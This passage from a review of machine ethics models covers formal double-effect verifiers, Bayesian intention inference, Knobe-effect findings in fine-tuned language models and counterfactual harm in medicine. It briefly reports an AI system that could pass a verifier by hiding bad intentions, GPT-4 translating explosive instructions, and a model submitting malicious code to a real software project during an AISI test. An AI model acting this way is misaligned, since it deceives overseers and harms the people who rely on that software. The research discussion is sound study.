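| Footbridge | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Loop | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Loop, with the man pushed onto it | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

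The results in the last column match Kamm's view, but for a different reason. Her distinction depends on what the agent is aiming at, while the program checks whether anybody put the victim in place. The program would still allow an agent to turn the trolley in order to hit a man who was already on the loop.

Researchers have also changed their minds about which verdict such a program should give. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, describes an earlier program that applied double effect and forbade turning the trolley in the loop case. They counted this as agreement with most people, relying on a 2007 summary by Mikhail that listed the action as impermissible. Their later paper instead cites the survey by Hauser and colleagues, in which a small majority considered it permissible.

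### Other definitions of a means

In that earlier program, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote separate rules for each trolley case without defining what counts as a means. The rules labelled each death as an intentional or unintentional killing. In the footbridge case, a death was intentional if the object that stopped the train was human. The program then ruled out every action that involved an intentional killing. It could still push a rock if one stood on the bridge instead of a man.

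Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that this gives the program the moral answer in advance. In each new case, a programmer has to decide which killings are intentional before the program can forbid them. Their own model keeps the description of the world free of moral labels, apart from a list of rights such as staying alive, and puts the ethical rules in a separate layer.

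Their definition of a means follows the chain of events that actually occurs. A harm is a means if the action leads to it and it then brings about something good or prevents something bad. Pushing the man leads to a crash, the crash stops the train, and stopping the train prevents the other deaths, so the crash is a means. They don't test intention separately, because they assume that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it.

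Berreby and colleagues avoid defining causes by counterfactuals because such definitions can miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so a simple counterfactual test would not count the throw as a cause, even though it broke the bottle.

The deletion test also has trouble with backups. Suppose five people are on the main track and two heavy men stand together on the loop. Either man could stop the trolley alone, but it will kill both. If the program deletes either man, the other still stops the trolley, so each death counts as a side effect. F2 gives 5 − 2 = 3 per moment, and the program allows the agent to kill two men where it would have forbidden killing one. Following the chain of events gives the more sensible result, since the crash that kills the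 men also stops the trolley.

A counterfactual test can handle this if it removes both harms at once, though someone has to tell the program which harms to remove together. Pereira and Saptawijaya model two allied countries that bomb civilians to terrorise an enemy into ending a war. Either country's killings would be enough to end it, so they ask whether the war would have ended if neither country had killed civilians. It would not have, so the program forbids the bombing. When the bombs are aimed at a military target and civilians die nearby, the war would have ended without their deaths, so the program allows the bombing.

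Deleting a whole person rather than a single event avoids the closeness problem on the footbridge, because it removes the man's body along with his death. But the test breaks down when the same person is both harmed and helped. Suppose a drug relieves a patient's pain but also makes the patient drowsy. If the program deletes every formula about the patient, it deletes the pain relief too, so the drowsiness looks like a means of relieving the pain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge a similar problem with a bat that breaks a window, and call their definition "far from perfect".

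Other researchers build the doctrine into causal models. In 2016 Bentzen applied it to a robot dilemma studied by Alan Winfield, using a model with actions, causes, intentions and utilities. An action is permissible if a particular formula is true in the model. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presented HERA, a software library for robots that continues this approach. HERA can evaluate the same situation by double effect, by utilitarianism and by a principle modelled on Pareto improvement (making some people better off and nobody worse off), so an engineer can see where the principles give different results without describing the situation again.

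According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, Lindner and colleagues (2019) require that no negative consequence be a means to the goal. This is narrower than F4, which covers links between any bad effect and any good one, even one the agent wasn't pursuing.

### What a system has to disclose

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that nobody can apply the test by watching behaviour alone. They imagine two driverless cars with the same options and the same utilities, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog. The first car does so only to spare the human, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill one whenever it can. Only the first car complies with the doctrine, although both act the same way.

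Utilities don't determine what a system intends either. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. The verifier therefore needs access at every moment to what the system intends and what it is prohibited from doing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this the gray box requirement. A black box, which reveals only its inputs and actions, cannot meet it. The prover would lack the information to establish a good intention, so the box could not pass F3a, but this would not be evidence that it had violated the doctrine.

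Disclosing only some intentions may be worse than disclosing none. F3a requires proof of a good intention, while F3b is satisfied whenever there is no proof of a bad one. A system that reported its good intentions and concealed its bad ones would pass both. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that asking a system to state its intentions means relying on its honesty.

A classical planning program receives an explicit goal and searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve it, so its intention is known. For these planners, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a simpler definition, under which a harm is a means to an effect if the harm is a precondition of an earlier step in the plan. As stated, the definition doesn't check that the effect depends on that step, so it could also count harms that contributed nothing to the effect. The test is harder to apply to systems that only maximise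 a reward, because engineers would have to break each state of the world into separate good and bad components and add explicit goals.

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply such a test to agents built on language models. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examines which family of moral theory the models' reasoning resembles, not whether a particular plan uses harm as a means. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces research on the moral judgment of such agents through the same broad families of theory, plus virtue ethics.

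To apply the planner version of the test to an agent that writes out a plan before acting, somebody would have to translate the plan into formulae, including its harmful effects, which the agent may not have mentioned. The written plan would also have to match what the agent was really pursuing.

### Objections to the verdicts

The example of the two cars also illustrates a philosophical objection to the intention clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument, made by McCarthy and by Scanlon, that an agent's intentions don't determine whether an action is permissible. On this view, a bad intention shows a flaw in how the agent deliberated, but it cannot make an otherwise permissible action impermissible. If the second car used the verifier to choose its actions, hitting the dog would fail F3b and hitting the human would presumably fail F2, so no option would pass, even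 though the car should plainly hit the dog.

A defender could reply that the test is for approving systems rather than choosing actions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest asking whether an agent would comply at all times, and a car that likes killing dogs will presumably kill some when it has no need to. This is a good reason to keep the car off the road, but the defender has still conceded the objection for the single action. Another option is to drop F3b and keep F4, which doesn't mention intentions. Neither verdict in the simulations would change, though someone persuaded by Scanlon might want an independent reason for keeping F4.

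A description of someone's intentions can also contain an unnoticed moral judgment. Suppose somebody turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. People may say that this person intended the workman's death, yet deny that the bystander who saves five intended the death of the one. Experiments by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A programmer writing the axioms about intention could be influenced in the same way, and the program would then appear to derive a verdict that was already in its input. F4 is less exposed to this problem because the program works out the answer from the physical facts.

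But F4 forbids some actions that nearly everyone accepts. It applies to any effect with negative utility, however small, so it forbids a dentist from probing a tooth and using the patient's pain to find the problem. It also forbids a soldier from throwing himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, since they would die if the program deleted him, and it treats him the same as someone who pushes another soldier onto the grenade. A partial remedy is to follow the weaker, secular versions of the doctrine and set a higher γ for actions that fail F4, instead of always forbidding them. That would help in the dentist's case, but the program would still need a variable for consent to distinguish the two soldiers.

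The verifier can also allow too much, because it judges each action separately. Suppose the agent could save five people by sending the trolley down a track with one person on it or down another with three. The actions score 4 and 2 per moment, both above 0.5, and both pass the means test. The program would therefore allow the agent to kill three people when killing one would be enough. The fifth condition might have prevented this, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain it as requiring that the action be unavoidable. Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier program had a second step that compared the number of deaths in each permissible option and kept the options with the better outcome.

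## Intention as a graded quantity: a model fitted to human judgments

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's verifier needs access to an agent's intentions, and it returns only yes or no. Someone watching a stranger at a switch has to infer the intention from what the stranger does, and may be more or less sure of the inference. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models this inference mathematically. The model estimates the probability that the agent meant to harm someone, then combines it with the number of lives saved to predict how likely people are to call the action permissible.

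### From an action to an intention

The model represents the agent's choice as an influence diagram, which is a causal model with extra nodes for decisions and utilities. In the switch case, saving the five is worth 5 to the agent and the death of the one is worth −1. Throwing the switch also slightly lowers the agent's utility, so an agent with nothing to gain takes the default action of leaving it alone.

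To find out what the agent intends, the program compares the best plan before and after removing some outcomes from the diagram. The agent intends those outcomes if removing them changes the plan and removing only some of them would not. If the program removes the death of the one, the agent still throws the switch, so the death is a side effect. If it removes the rescue of the five, the agent leaves the switch alone, so the agent intends to save them. This test checks whether the agent would still have a reason to act, while the logical means test checks whether the five would survive without the victim.

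The test applies to whole plans. Suppose a trolley is heading towards one person on the main track, and a switch can divert it onto a side track with five people. A second switch can then send it from the side track onto an empty one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to permit throwing the first switch if the agent also means to throw the second, and the model counts the lives saved by the two actions together.

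An observer doesn't know what the agent wants, so the model uses Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability:

P(explanation | action) = P(action | intention) × P(intention | desires and norm) × P(desires and norm) / P(action)

An explanation combines an intention, a set of desires and a norm, which is either that all lives count equally or that loved ones count more. With the fitted values, the observer starts by assuming a 0.1 chance that the agent at the switch wants everyone on both tracks dead. Otherwise there is a 0.05 chance, separately for each track, that the agent wants the people on it dead. The probabilities are therefore about 0.81 that the agent wishes nobody harm, 0.10 that the agent wants both groups dead, and 0.04 that the agent wants only the people on the side track dead.

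The model also multiplies the value of each group by random noise, so well-meaning agents sometimes make the worse choice. If the noise follows a standard exponential distribution, they turn the trolley five times in six when this saves five people and kills one, but only one time in six when it saves one and kills five. Bayes' rule then puts the probability that an agent intended to kill at about 0.08 if they turned the trolley from five people onto one, and about 0.49 if they turned it from one onto five. The second probability is higher because few well-meaning agents would make that choice.

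### From an intention to a verdict

Let p be the probability that the agent intended harm, and L the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Two S-shaped curves convert these into scores between 0 and 1, and the model takes a weighted average:

intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × ((1 − p) − 0.7)))

lives score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (L − 0)))

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

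If the action saves four net lives, the lives score is 0.77. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the intention score from 0.80 to 0.01 and permissibility from about 0.80 to about 0.17.

The lives score can never add more than 0.2, so if the agent certainly intended harm, permissibility stays below 0.21 even if the action saves a million people. The earlier trolley experiments left open whether saving a hundred people would make up for using one as a means, and this formula implies that it would not. But no track in the experiment held more than five people, so that answer comes from the shape of the formula. The weight of 0.8 also understates how much lives matter, because the numbers of people on the tracks also affect the inferred intention.

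### The experiment and the fit

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and told them about Hank, who turned a trolley from one track to another. Each track held either one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. There were 11 layouts, all with a single person on at least one track. Participants answered yes or no to whether Hank's action was permissible, whether he acted in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he acted in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate which norm he seemed to follow.

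More participants judged the action permissible when it saved more lives. Fewer did when it killed the brother instead of a stranger, and saving the brother became less acceptable when it meant killing more strangers. In every layout, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save than to kill. The model reproduced these trends using a 0.55 probability that the agent favours loved ones, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers. Its predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three of the five listed parameters still reached 0.95.

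The second figure is some evidence that the fit isn't just due to many adjustable parameters. But the count of five leaves out the four constants in the S-shaped curves, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on layouts that weren't used in the fitting. The data are also averages, so a permissibility of 0.8 might mean that everyone was fairly confident, or that 80 people in 100 were certain and the rest disagreed.

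The weight of 0.8 was one of two parameters that could be dropped with little loss, so the experiment hardly determines how much intention should count against lives. This is probably because participants mostly inferred an intention to kill when the action saved no net lives, so intention and net lives saved usually varied together. That matters little for predicting answers to similar cases, but it matters a great deal for a machine that faces a case where a harmful plan would save many people.

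All 11 layouts also used the simple side track, where nobody's death helps to save anyone else. The correlation of 0.97 therefore shows how well the model detects malice and favouritism, but not how people treat harm as a means. For evidence on that, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on the loop case and on earlier findings that people approve of it less than the switch case.

### Hitting without killing

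In the loop case, the agent needs the trolley to hit the man, because otherwise it will carry on and kill the five. But the trolley would still stop if the man survived the collision, and the agent's plan would be the same. Under the model, the agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

The formula's result depends heavily on whether this counts as intending harm. If being hit by a trolley is a harm, p is 1 and permissibility is 0.16. If only the death is a harm, p is about 0.08, as in the switch case, and permissibility is 0.81. The two surveys described earlier found 56 and 72 per cent approval, and neither prediction is close to both figures.

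Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, show that whether the agent intends the man's death also depends on the choice of variables. Let H be 1 if the trolley hits the man, D be 1 if he dies, and S be 1 if the trolley stops in time. With the equations D = H and S = H, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If the programmer leaves out H and writes S = D, the agent intends the death. They suggest the second model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

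This is the closeness problem that Foot raised with her cave explorers. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) explains that it arises because intentions can be so fine-grained that in nearly any situation an agent need not intend harm. It can also arise without separating a cause from its effect, as in an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*. Someone agrees to break into a zoo and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper, and he pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal. Merging the shot and the death into one variable wouldn't help, because a model with a variable for "the first mammal dies" doesn't represent a human death that anyone could intend.

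One proposed answer is to treat anything sufficiently close to an intended event as intended too, but it is hard to find a standard of closeness that gives the verdicts its supporters want. Traditional defenders of double effect forbid an abortion to save a woman's life but allow a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman with cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the death of the fetus is a side effect in both cases on a narrow reading, and part of the means in both on a broad one.

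The encyclopedia also describes Warren Quinn's test, which is whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further a goal, and whether that involvement leads to harm. A program could look for intended events that involve a person and check whether they harm that person. The loop, the footbridge and the cave would all meet the test, however the programmer modelled the deaths. Quinn didn't always forbid such harm but required a larger benefit to justify it, so his version is closer to a weighted penalty than to a hard constraint. Like the logical means test, it would still need a way to recognise consent. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys versions of the objection and argues that two of them combine into an unsolved dilemma.

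### When disapproval comes first

Using intention to predict moral verdicts makes sense if people decide what someone intended before they judge whether it was wrong. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found evidence that the moral judgment can come first. Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a plan that will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. Of those who read this version, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read a version in which the plan would help the environment, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

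A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said he did so intentionally, compared with 30 per cent when it took them out of danger. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise may explain the difference in judgments of intention. Researchers now call the tendency to see bad side effects as more intentional than good ones the Knobe effect.

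The chairman intends neither effect by the test of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, since he would have approved the plan without either. Their experiment may be less exposed to the problem because it asked whether Hank acted "in order to" kill, and few people would say that the chairman approved the plan in order to harm the environment. The Knobe effect could still explain part of their results. When Hank turned the trolley onto more people than he saved, participants may have reasoned, as the model assumes, that well-meaning people rarely do this. Or they may have said he acted in order to kill because they disapproved of the result. The layouts don't separate these explanations well, because the outcomes that suggest malice are mostly the ones people condemn.

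Language models show the same asymmetry, mainly after further training (fine-tuning) to follow instructions and suit human preferences. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) gave models 40 scenarios with bad side effects and 40 with good ones. The models rated how intentional each effect was from 0 to 10. The table gives the average rating for bad effects minus the average for good ones.

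| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

For comparison, the difference was 3.15 in an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios. The differences before fine-tuning may be small because models trained only to continue text are bad at answering rating questions, rather than because those models were neutral.

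Raimondi and colleagues then reran the three smaller models, replacing one layer's internal activity with that of the version before fine-tuning. With the best choice of layer, the difference fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma. Average accuracy on four standard tests fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, though Mistral lost nearly 10 points on a test of truthfulness and gained about 6 on one of general knowledge.

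The Knobe effect may not be an error, because the ordinary word "intentionally" may be partly moral. But the doctrine of double effect needs a morally neutral judgment of intention. If an engineer used a fine-tuned model to judge whether a harm was intentional and passed the answer to a permissibility rule, moral disapproval could count twice, first in the model's answer and then in the rule.

### Blame without intention

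Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness that doesn't depend on intention. Like measures of counterfactual harm, it compares an action with what the agent could have done instead. For an action a, an alternative b and a bad outcome, it is:

blame = (P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b)) × (N − extra cost of b) / N

The program sets the first bracket to 0 if it is negative, and the extra cost to 0 if b is no more costly than a. It then repeats the calculation for every alternative and keeps the highest score. N is a number larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost lowers the score.

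In one of their examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who does nothing has no blame for the five, who would have died anyway, and a blame of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. Now suppose that pulling the lever would injure the agent's hand, at a cost of 2. With N at 10, the blame falls to 0.8 × 8/10 = 0.64, and with N at 4, it falls to 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the size of this reduction is somewhat subjective.

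In some cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the agent ought to have had instead of the agent's own. For example, a drunk driver may honestly believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a drug's side effects because he was too lazy to read the warnings.

Either blame or intention can be present without the other. The bystander who turns the trolley in the switch case doesn't intend the one death but is fully blameworthy for it, with a score of 1. Now suppose Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, a third man, Black, would certainly have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones intends the death, yet his blameworthiness is 0 because Smith would have died anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and add that such a backup is never certain in real life. A court would presumably also want to consider the intention.

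Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, calculated these scores from models learned from data. They surveyed people about trolley cases in which the switch works with a probability of 0.6 and the agent can also save everyone else by jumping in front of the train. Someone who throws the switch to save five people has a blame score of 0 for their deaths when compared with doing nothing, but 0.307 when compared with every alternative, including self-sacrifice. Hammond and Belle had no human ratings of blame to compare with these scores, so they checked only that the scores were zero where they expected zero and higher where they expected some blame.

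### Intentions in trained systems

All these calculations start from a diagram of what the agent wants and believes, and a trained neural network doesn't come with one. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, therefore propose a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system still acts the same way. If it acts differently, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. Their definition also corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, under which a video recommender could intend its user to keep "watching" by falling asleep with the app on, even though it can't influence whether the user falls asleep.

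Ward and colleagues applied the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

They also asked GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the person to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the person help.

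Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the prompt named C-4, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have already recognised them, and seeing the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because it assumes that the experimenter and the system share the same causal model.

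*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem of inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour. We can work out what a dog believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what dogs want. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which one is correct.

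Looking inside a system may narrow the possible explanations of its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model that moved through grid mazes towards a goal. In mazes with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether it was pursuing the key or had misunderstood the task. The researchers trained probes, which are small programs that decode information from a network's internal activity, and recovered the model's rough internal map of its own position and the goal's. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map.

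A similar probe might have shown whether GPT-4 recognised the C-4 instructions. But researchers train probes on examples with known answers. They can easily label the position of a goal in a maze, but to label a model's intentions they would already need the knowledge that the probe is supposed to provide.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had this difficulty in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. AISI reported that it could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. The evidence AISI had analysed so far was mixed.

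## Harm as a counterfactual quantity: two treatments and a drug dose

Two doctors with equally good intentions can prescribe drugs that do different amounts of harm, so a test of intention won't help a program choose between the drugs. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm without mentioning intention, by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action.

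Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival is 80 per cent with either, so minimising expected deaths gives no reason to prefer one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness doesn't distinguish the treatments either, because it subtracts one overall probability of death from another. Yet according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it doesn't kill anyone who would have survived untreated.

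To quantify this preference, they build a causal model in which patients vary in three independent hidden traits. Half of patients are robust, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2.

- Untreated patients survive if they are robust.
- Patients on treatment 1 survive if they are robust or not resistant.
- Patients on treatment 2 survive if they are not allergic.

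The death rate on treatment 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as on treatment 2. A treatment harms a patient if the patient dies on it but would have survived untreated. This is impossible with treatment 1, because the patient would have to be both robust and not robust, so the expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 harms patients who are robust and allergic, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

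### Harm aversion

The general definition uses utilities, so it also covers outcomes other than life and death:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

benefit = average of max(0, actual utility − utility under the default action)

The averages cover everything that could have happened to the same person under the default action, given what did happen. To find the expected harm before acting, the program also averages over the action's possible results. This definition of harm is narrower than the one in some work on driverless cars, where harm means the probability of injury, regardless of what would have happened otherwise.

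Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Both treatments raise survival by 0.3, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. A program that maximises expected utility responds only to this difference, so it will accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit.

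Their alternative is to maximise a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

Here U is the ordinary utility, h is the harm and λ (lambda) is the agent's harm aversion. The agent accepts one more unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses treatment 1 whenever λ is positive. If treatment 2 killed only 15 per cent of patients, it would score 0.85 − 0.075λ, and the agent would choose it as long as λ was below two thirds, because harm lowers a treatment's score but is not a hard constraint.

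Harm aversion is different from risk aversion. In another example, Alice has made an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80 to her. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It is penalised for market swings it didn't cause, so it prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so it counts the extra $10 as harmless. However, it makes the trade only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, which leaves Alice with about a 16 per cent chance of a large loss.

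### Objectives that score only outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that no adjustment to the ordinary objective, such as scoring a death on treatment 2 worse than a death on treatment 1, can replace counterfactuals in every environment. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including the usual reward functions. For each one, some change in how outcomes arise will lead an agent that maximises it to take strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains after the change.

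The theorem requires that the default action and at least two others overlap in value, meaning the best result of each is better than the worst result of any other. Most medical decisions meet this condition. It would fail if, say, a patient preferred dying with treatment to surviving without it.

Two drugs, A and B, illustrate the proof. Both give 80 per cent survival. In one world, A harms nobody and B kills some patients who would have lived untreated. In the other, the reverse is true. The survival rates are the same in both worlds, so an objective that scores only outcomes must rank the drugs the same way in both. Ranking A higher leads to needless harm in the second world, and ranking B higher leads to it in the first.

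This shows that a suitable change exists, but not that it is likely. The proof also creates a difficulty for the proposed remedy, which is to maximise harm-penalised utility. Doing so is never strictly harmful if the agent has the right causal model. But an agent that had only survival rates to learn from couldn't tell which of the two worlds it was in, so it couldn't learn that model.

### A dose of aripiprazole

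Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to data from several randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose. The default action was a dose of zero, so a patient was harmed if their symptoms ended up worse than they would have been without the drug.

The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. In a separate comparison, a dose somewhat below the maximum could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average improvement by only 2 per cent. Halving the expected harm reduced the improvement by just 0.2 per cent.

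The harm was tiny to begin with, so these percentages sound more impressive than they are. Under Richens and colleagues' formula and parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Lowering the dose to roughly 16.3 mg cuts expected harm by 90 per cent, to about 0.0005 points, and gives up about 0.2 points of improvement. A λ of 100 is therefore less extreme than it looks. Richens and colleagues defend a large value by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

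The calculation also leaves out side effects, because the utility is just the improvement in symptoms. A doctor might well lower the dose because of side effects, but this model gives no way to calculate by how much.

### What survival rates leave open

The zero for treatment 1 and the 0.1 for treatment 2 depend on the assumed causal model. A trial would show that half of untreated patients survive and that 80 per cent survive on either treatment. It could not show whether a particular patient who died on treatment 2 would have lived without it, because nobody can both take a treatment and not take it.

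The survival rates do limit the expected harm. The share of patients who die on a treatment but would have survived untreated can't exceed the share who die on it (0.2) or the share who would survive untreated (0.5). It can be zero, since everyone who dies on the treatment might have died of the disease without it. The expected harm of either treatment is therefore between 0 and 0.2. For treatment 2, the exact value depends on which patients have the allergy.

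| Patients allergic to treatment 2 | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who would have died untreated | 0.3 | 0 |
| The same share of both groups | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Only those who would have survived untreated | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All three rows fit the same trial results. Richens and colleagues chose the middle row by assuming that robustness and allergy are independent. For treatment 1, they assumed that the drug does nothing when it fails. The aripiprazole result needs a similar assumption, that the random part of a patient's symptoms would be the same with and without the drug. If the random parts in those two cases were independent, the expected harm would be larger.

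They acknowledge that the true causal model is often unknown, and suggest using the upper limit on harm instead. This ensures that the agent never does more harm for a given benefit than λ allows. But the upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so both would score 0.8 − 0.2λ, and the cautious version could not distinguish them as the definition was meant to. If λ were above 1.5, the program would leave patients untreated.

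Observational data can sometimes narrow the limits. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain how researchers can combine a randomized trial with records of patients who chose their own treatment. Together, these show how each treatment would affect the people who wanted it and those who didn't. Even then, researchers can usually only put limits on harm, not calculate it exactly.

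### Choosing the default action

Even with a perfect causal model, the expected harm of an action depends on the default it is compared with. The following table shows the expected harm of each action against each possible default, calculated with the model of Richens and colleagues.

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
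| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

The default action always has zero harm, because the program compares it with itself. If the default is treatment 2, treatment 1 becomes harmful, since 16 per cent of patients would die on it but survive on treatment 2.

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question, and use examples to show how context can determine it. If guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1, so giving nothing is harmful. A bystander has no such duty, so the default is doing nothing and the bystander's inaction harms nobody. Similarly, Alice doesn't harm Bob by declining to give him a set of golf clubs, unless she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for them.

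These verdicts seem right, but they depend mostly on the choice of default. To know that a clerk should hand over the clubs, the programmer must already know what people owe each other. Distinguishing Foot's tram driver from Thomson's bystander takes the same kind of judgment, which the programmer has to supply because the definition only records it. Richens and colleagues reply that treatment effects need a baseline too, and that nobody expects the definition of a treatment effect to provide one. That is true, but choosing a placebo as the comparison in a trial seldom settles who was to blame.

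### Objections from statisticians

Sarvet and Stensrud contrast this counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in the interventionist sense if patients with the same known characteristics do worse, on average, with it than without it. Treatments 1 and 2 both raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent, so neither is harmful in this sense. A randomised trial is enough to establish this.

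They argue that this fits medical practice better. Doctors routinely accept a new treatment as no worse than an old one when the average results are equal, even though some patients would have done better on the old one, and nobody accuses the doctors of breaking the rule to do no harm.

The most important practical objection is that more people will generally die if policy-makers give extra weight to counterfactual harm. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available. It scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so a program with λ above 3 withholds the treatment, and 50 of every 100 patients die instead of 20. With the λ of 100 from the drug example, the program would withhold treatment 2 even if it killed only 1 per cent of patients.

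A defender could say that a death caused by a doctor is worse than a death from disease, and that λ expresses how much worse. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that no one can ever observe which deaths the doctor caused and which the disease caused, so no one can check afterwards whether the policy achieved its aim. They also quote the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach.

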